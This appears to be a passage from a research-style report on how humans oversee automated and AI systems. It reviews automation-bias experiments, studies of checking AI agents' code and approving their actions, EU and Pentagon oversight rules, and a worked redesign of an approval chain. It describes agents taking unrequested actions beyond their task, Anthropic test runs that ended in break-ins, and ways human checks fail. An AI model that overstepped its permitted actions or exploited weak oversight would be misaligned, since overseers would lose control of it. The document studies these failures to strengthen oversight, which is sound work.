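Even at face value, the effect of hindsight is limited. Knowing the ending roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it, and at most multiplied them by 3.5. At that rate, people who would have judged a risk to be 5% beforehand would judge it to be about 10% afterward, or 16% at the extreme. Investigators have much more detail than the students did and may be more or less prone to the bias, but the finding that the Gettysburg shootdown was "entirely avoidable", as Air Force Times reports, still deserves somewhat less weight.

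Hindsight is less of a problem with warnings written before the event, such as the Babcock & Wilcox memo and the analyst's note about Minab, because the writers did not yet know the outcome. But it can still make those warnings stand out from everything else that was on people's desks. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." To judge whether Knight's staff should have acted on 97 emails, it would help to know how many other automatic messages they received that month.

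Hindsight bias can also spread through written accounts. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on the subject, found that more biased writers produced more distorted accounts, and that reading these accounts could increase the reader's own bias. An officer who learns about the Vincennes from a report that makes the airliner seem easy to identify may be less prepared for an ambiguous contact.

### When an inquiry also assigns blame

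Many of these inquiries could end careers, which affects what witnesses tell investigators. The Black Hawk investigation led to criminal charges, and a witness who might face a court-martial has good reason to say little. According to TWZ, a senior officer assured reporters after the Gettysburg report that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved", but the Navy blacked out the details.

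An account can also spread blame too widely. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. That explanation fits the evidence so far, but it is also convenient for anyone who made one of the larger decisions, such as ordering an overwhelming first-day attack. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to condemn people who err in a fallible system without also improving the system, but his argument doesn't excuse those with the power to improve it.

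### What near misses and accident rates add

A near miss is an error that did no serious harm, either because somebody caught it or by luck. Near misses are more common than disasters, and they can show which checks work. People may also speak more freely when nobody has died. Several of the failures followed a relevant near miss. Davis-Besse came before Three Mile Island, and Knight made a mistake with test data ten months before it collapsed.

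American civil aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, but Davis-Besse shows the limits of this requirement, since the event was recorded as a valve problem.

Voluntary reports can't give a rate. If they double in a year, people may be making more mistakes or may trust the reporting system more. A rate also needs a count of the occasions on which something could have gone wrong, such as the Navy's flight hours, NORAD's conferences or Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. The six break-ins in Anthropic's runs come to about 1 in 23,500. Nobody has published equivalent figures for target records or for aircraft that Aegis crews misidentified before correcting the error, although those figures would show how good the human checks are.

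### How well the four explanations fit

Perrow's explanation, which rests on the system's structure, fits the last minute of the Patriot cases well. OpenAI's agents also used a shared service in a way nobody had planned, which is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. His explanation hardly fits Minab, where the wrong record led to a strike through the same steps as a correct one would have, and people had years to correct it.

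Snook's practical drift fits the Gettysburg, where people had grown used to faulty IFF, and parts of the Black Hawk case. It does not fit Knight making an untested change in 2005 or headquarters abolishing a post in Iraq, because those were single decisions. High-reliability researchers could point to ignored small failures in most of the cases, but they would still need to show that safer organisations ignore fewer such failures.

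Leveson asks who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits and what stopped them. Every row has an answer, but this is limited support for her approach, since almost any accident can look like missing control once it has happened. Her approach is more useful for choosing repairs. For example, SAC's instruction to compare NORAD's results with the direct signals gave a particular officer better feedback before a particular action.

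Ding's theory, which emphasizes how the military buys and develops its systems, fits these cases better than might be expected, given that it was built on a few software failures. The Minab case strengthens it. Congress's auditors said in 2020 that the main targeting database was "unable to meet current needs", the Los Angeles Times reports, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine still treated the database as authoritative in 2026. The theory explains little about the AWACS crew's missing handover or the analyst who trusted a chatbot.

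## What experiments show about people who check machines and each other

Accident reports rarely count the errors that people caught. In an experiment, researchers plant the errors, so they can measure how many a checker misses and whether a second person or better training reduces that number.

### Watching a reliable machine

Research on how well people check machines began with aircraft cockpits. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simulator by hand while an automated system checked for faults, and they were asked to step in when it missed one. Those whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system kept switching between high and low reliability. But when watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. Dependable automation therefore seems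 most likely to reduce vigilance when people have something else to do.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka's team told them that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

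| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without an aid rarely missed the six unannounced events, so the events were not hard to see. The students with the aid did better overall because the aid was usually right, but they made errors that the others did not. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would see the improvement and could overlook the new errors.

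The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map was a better predictor of errors. The correlation between this feeling and following wrong instructions was 0.66, which is strong, though it doesn't show which caused the other.

Professionals can make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights that gave them similar chances to miss events or follow wrong instructions. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing readings that had not been there, so investigators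 have reason to compare witnesses' accounts with recorded data.

### Adding a second person

Skitka then tested whether a colleague would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

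If each person independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, roughly the average here, both members of a pair would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 out of six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though not necessarily a small one. The pairs therefore behaved more like the highly dependent checkers in the nuclear industry's formulas than like independent ones. The co-pilots were also busy with their sums and had to tell the pilot what they saw, so a co-pilot whose only job was to check might have done better.

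The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned about the two types of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not clearly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

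A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results suggest that training can still reduce it, and a short explanation that cuts one type of error by a third is worth giving. But Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that training does not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. For example, a trained person may still have no time to look at the gauges.

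### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little good evidence to say whether this reduces errors.

In a randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018), 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted two errors. Of those who double-checked, 33% noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of those who did not. All of those who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the others. With so few pairs, the difference in the dose result could have been due to chance.

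Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. Where the hospital required a double-check, carrying it out made no clear difference to the error rate. In nearly all of these checks, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. This may explain why the checks did so little, since a nurse who already knows the expected answer can easily confirm it without working it out.

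### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and the researchers had secretly set it to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. They consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. The table shows how often they followed its wrong answers.

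| Experiment | Participants | Condition | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359, including 121 with no chatbot | No time limit or reward | 79.8% |
| 2 | 485 | No time limit | 74.6% |
| 2 | | 30 seconds a question | 72.3% |
| 3 | 450 | No reward or feedback | 80.0% |
| 3 | | Payment for correct answers, with immediate feedback | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of answers right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. Their confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people without it, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

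Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the study for the university's business school, says the danger was deference to AI rather than AI itself. But deference also produced most of the improvement when the chatbot was right. Based on the first experiment's figures, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time and people used it in the same way. That may be good enough for someone who wants more correct answers, but it is little help to an organisation that employs a person specifically to catch the machine's mistakes.

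The time limit made people less accurate, but it did not make them follow wrong answers more often. Across all three experiments, however, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer compared with rejecting it and getting the question right, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). This is partly because hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one. A checker with 30 seconds may therefore need help finding the right answer as well as encouragement to doubt the machine.

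Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The feedback also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, whereas someone approving targets or ship boardings might not learn of a system's errors for months.

Payment alone also helped a little in another study. In The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers used a model that usually got their questions wrong. Accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it, and payment raised accuracy with AI to 16%. The share of people willing to admit they did not know fell from 44% to 3%, and payment raised this only to 8%. When a checker in a chain of command stops saying "I don't know", everyone above loses a useful warning.

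Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that slow people down, such as making them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a supervisor who asks staff which system they prefer could easily choose a less safe one.

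### Checking an AI agent's code

Checking an agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the person has to judge finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two others, with a comment explaining the fault, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the last two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

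Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Time alone may not explain why they caught it, because finding and repairing a defect also takes time.

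Self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Someone who uses an agent every day can get faster at delegating without getting better at checking.

Overall, people found hidden defects at about the same rate before seeing an obvious failure (39%) as they did later in the session (40%). They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the obvious failure came immediately before, but only 1 of 11 when they completed a correct task in between. This is weak evidence that the effect of seeing a failure fades quickly, because the second figure comes from only six people.

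Feedback on the first three tasks may have helped more. Before starting the second set, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of this improvement could have come from practice.

The researchers also recorded typing, eye movements and heart rates to see whether these showed when someone was checking properly. Eye movements were not a reliable guide, and heart rates did not distinguish success from failure. People who caught defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code. A manager who measured oversight by counting clicks might therefore reward people who catch fewer defects.

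### Approving one action after another

Agents can also ask permission before they act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of handling these requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

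| Method | People | Requests for approval | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user wrote rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules reduced the number of requests, but they gave worse protection than reviewing each action individually. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent then asked to take an action they had not requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action. Yan did not establish why. The rules also did not clearly reduce the total time people spent, including the time to write them.

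The model let eight necessary actions through and referred all seven unrequested ones to the user. People still approved those seven actions 46% of the time, so asking for approval at the right times does not guarantee a good decision.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. One unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and most people in every group allowed it. A person might also welcome a $12 insurance policy they had forgotten to ask for. Excluding the airport call, people who wrote rules still approved about 61% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve each action. But no participant's real money or messages were at risk, and Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

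The study lasted about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests start approving them without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request did not give enough information, for instance showing only a short command that would run a much longer script. These reports can't show how often approval fails, since people seldom report an agent that behaved well.

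*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than a real preference. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired person's clicks as permission to stop asking.

Even an alert person may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. For example, someone might reasonably allow an agent to open a customer list and, an hour later, to email a supplier. If the email contains the list, the problem appears only when the two actions are considered together.

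*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only the higher-impact or more uncertain actions. This is sensible, but Yan's results suggest that companies should measure how people handle those requests before assuming that fewer requests will lead to better decisions.

### How much a person can review

The number of reviewers an organisation needs depends partly on how well a system can identify its own doubtful work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

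Several agents can produce work faster than a person can read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. The paper is a risk analysis, and few experiments have tested this.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with a lead agent and several other agents on three experiments. The lead agent introduced the most errors and caught many of its own. The person's catches of others' errors made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and the lead agent's catches of others' errors made up 18%, 25% and 22%.

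The person and the agents tended to notice different things. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The person made mistakes too, and once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk, which the lead agent corrected after looking at the files. This kind of team has some of the independence that Skitka's pairs lacked, because its members use different evidence. The percentages cover only errors that somebody found, so we can't tell from them how many everyone missed.

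### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The planted errors in these experiments were far more common than most real errors. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and a third of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks had a hidden defect. In Anthropic's security tests, about 1 run in 23,500 led to a break-in. Someone who reviewed 50 runs every working day would see one break-in roughly every two years.

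The early cockpit experiments suggest that people may be less vigilant when errors are that rare. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla's then president tested its Autopilot driving system in 2016 and became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while dealing with emails and calls. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. On the other hand, professionals know their work better than students know a simulator, and they have much more to lose from a mistake. The laboratory error rates therefore can't simply be applied to a missile crew or a control room.

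The experiments also cover only a small part of a chain of command. Most had one person checking one machine, and none had more than two people working as a team. None followed a doubtful report through an analyst, an officer and a commander to see where the doubt disappeared. A military exercise could test this by planting a wrong grid reference in some reports and giving only some of the commanders access to the original camera feed.

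## What rules ask of human overseers and what organisations can change

Lawmakers and armed forces often require a person to oversee automated systems, but experiments show that people miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch. Two prominent rules are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers civilian systems, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

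*Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, applies to "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It requires makers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, spot malfunctions and interpret their output. Overseers must also be able to reject or reverse that output and stop the system safely, for example with a button.

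Makers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may only partly help, since Skitka's training on such errors reduced one kind but not the other. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to competent people with enough authority and support. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may review in a day.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage from the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If a stadium camera matches a visitor to a banned fan, a lookalike could fool two stewards who compare the same two photographs, but a steward who asks for an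 identity document has separate evidence. Police and border agencies can skip the second person where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match in their work could lead to an arrest.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

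### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The current public text of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A person can also exercise this judgement well before the weapon fires, by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

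The directive is more specific about equipment, requiring displays to show which actions the operator must take, which the system will take, and the system's status. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt for more input. Better displays might have helped the staff who in 2003 ordered a Patriot battery to ready its launchers without expecting it to fire, or the Gettysburg's new shift, who did not know their IFF was unreliable.

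Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this for urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supervised systems do not need this approval if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is the kind of work Patriot and Aegis do. The Pentagon directive that sets these rules also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover planning software like Maven. That would change if the Pentagon adopted CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon.

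The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an updated directive by 3 September and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee wants to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which would make the standard harder to drop but no more precise.

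The Pentagon's targeting doctrine changed in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the unpublished document describes AI that would start actions while people monitor them, which would put those people on the loop rather than in it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible if the doctrine is about future systems and the official meant current ones.

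### The case against relying on approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check makes a system easier to defend. For example, a benefits office whose fraud-detection software wrongly flags hundreds of families might answer every complaint by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision.

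Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both. The benefits office would have to test how often its caseworkers overturned wrong flags before it could rely on the caseworkers as a safeguard.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human overseer to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. Three Mile Island is one of her examples. Her idea also fits the Gettysburg's new shift, whom investigators criticised for trusting equipment that nobody had told them was faulty. It fits the Vincennes's adviser less well, because the correct altitude was on the console in front of him.

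Military Times reported similar concerns from a September 2026 hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Measuring how often approval stops a mistake would require that information.

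The Pentagon may not be monitoring some of its AI systems after deployment. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

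### The case for keeping it

An approval leaves a record of who accepted a risk. The directive's duty of care covers people who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it, so an inquiry can look beyond the last person in the chain. Approval also takes time, which is useful when an action can't be undone and waiting does little harm.

People have also stopped real errors. The commission opened its hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when an American patrol met two young men firing a machine gun from a car to celebrate their brother's wedding. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire.

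Ellison could see the man's face, but an officer who approves a target from a list has no comparable information. The story is therefore a good argument for human judgement, but a weaker one for requiring an officer to sign off on each target.

Green's objection is strongest when an organisation could justify using a system only by promising human approval. It is a poor reason to remove approval from a system that will stay in use anyway, since removing the caseworker would not make the benefits software more accurate. The organisation would do better to change the conditions in which people give approval.

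### Giving checkers better evidence

Giving each checker an independent source of information is the change best supported by real events. NORAD's officers could reject the false warnings of 1980 because they had data from the sensors themselves. The organisation has to pay for a second sensor or database, and it loses time whenever the two sources disagree. It also has to make sure that checkers look at their own sources. One way is to have the second checker record a finding before seeing the first checker's, which is similar to a design that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

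Reports should also carry their provenance, a record of where each claim came from and what has happened to it since. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had to find this out for themselves. The Pentagon now requires similar records for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, teams must record the models and significant datasets they used. The rules treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. They are too new to show results, and they do not cover intelligence reports. Provenance makes a report longer, and an analyst may have to keep a source secret, but even a note such as "one source, not checked" would help a commander.

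Telling the team making the decision about known faults takes little time. On the Gettysburg, it would have taken a sentence or two at the change of shift. However, the evidence for doing this comes from accidents, and nobody has compared ships that do it well with ships that do it badly. Too many warnings can also hide the important one, as the alarms did at Three Mile Island. It makes sense to start with faults that change what other evidence means, such as an IFF display that leaves out friendly replies.

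Rehearsing failures shows whether the checks work. A manager can plant a wrong record among real requests, see who finds it and tell the checkers how they did. Such feedback may have helped the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Mysyshyn told the commission that tests should include realistic time pressure and establish whether operators can interrupt the system. But rehearsals take people away from their normal work, and test data can get into live systems, as it did at NORAD and Knight.

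### Changing who decides and how much

If every check has a named owner, people are less likely to assume that somebody else has done it. Babcock & Wilcox's warning about emergency cooling stayed unanswered for months because no one person had to settle it. The owner also needs enough time and authority to do the check. Without them, naming an owner only decides who will be blamed if something goes wrong. A committee can also be a poor owner. In May 2026, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the senior group steering the department's work on civilian harm had stopped meeting, Military Times reports.

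Hegseth's memo of 28 September also uses named owners, but to shorten the approval process for getting counter-drone systems to operators. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, each approval hurdle gets a responsible person, a deadline and a route for escalating delays, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These rules should stop requests from getting lost, but requiring an explanation only for rejections could make approval the easier choice. If the aim were to catch mistakes, asking for a short reason either way would be better. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves work, provided somebody competent decides what counts as a material change. Even a small change can create risk, as it did when Knight Capital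 moved one counter in its code and did not retest the function that depended on it.

Giving junior staff the authority to stop an operation, as aircraft carriers do on the flight deck, lets the people closest to the evidence make the decision. The Berkeley team did not measure how many accidents this prevented. Needless stops waste time, but staff will soon learn not to stop anything if they have to justify each stop to an angry manager.

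Limiting the number of decisions per reviewer gives each reviewer time to check properly. Someone who needs ten minutes for a careful check can do at most 48 in an eight-hour day. If an AI agent sends 400 requests a day, the organisation needs nine reviewers or has to let the agent do less. The evidence for a limit is indirect and comes mainly from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants spent longer on tasks where they caught the hidden defect. No study has established a safe number of reviews per day, so each organisation would have to find its own limit by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

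Reducing handovers leaves fewer points at which a doubt can get lost. If one controller had been responsible for every aircraft over northern Iraq in 1994, nobody would have needed to hand over the Black Hawks. But that controller would also have had more to watch, and cutting a level can remove a real check. There is little direct evidence for this measure, so it is safest to start by removing steps where the person has neither separate information nor the power to refuse.

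### A four-person chain, redesigned

Suppose a photo-storage company uses an AI agent to clear out abandoned accounts. Deleting an account destroys the customer's photos for good, so four people handle each request. They all rely on the agent's account list, which is sometimes out of date.

| Person | Old chain | New chain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Forwards the agent's request | Compares it with the task, adds any known faults and can stop the agent |
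| Coordinator | Shortens the request to fit a form | Step removed |
| Manager | Approves the form | Looks up the account in the billing system before reading the agent's reasons |
| Director | Signs what the manager has approved | Reads the original request and the manager's finding, and decides at most 50 a day |

The company removes the coordinator's step because the coordinator had no separate evidence and could not refuse a request. Shortening the request also did harm, because it could remove important caveats. If the agent had written, "No log-ins found, but the records before 2024 are missing", the form would have reduced this to "Inactive".

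Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests concern paying customers whom the list shows as lapsed. Nothing in the old chain would reveal this, so all 20 accounts could be deleted. If the manager checks the billing system and misses 10% of such errors, 2 accounts would still be deleted, even if the director catches none. The billing check takes six minutes per request, one more than the coordinator used to spend, so the new chain needs about 17 more hours of work per 1,000 requests. The director needs 20 working days to decide them all, but this delay matters little when the photos have been there for years.

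The billing system can't reveal every mistake. For example, a customer with a free account may be in hospital. The company therefore emails the customer and hides the account for 30 days before deleting it. This uses some storage, but the company can undo the first step, and the email alerts the person most likely to know that the agent is wrong.

The agent also has to be unable to bypass the chain, so it has no permission to delete anything, and separate software deletes only the accounts that the director has approved. The manager opens the billing system directly, because a screenshot from the agent would not be independent evidence. Software could compare the two lists in seconds, and the company should probably use it for this, as long as the manager remains responsible for the check and regularly tests it with accounts known to be active.
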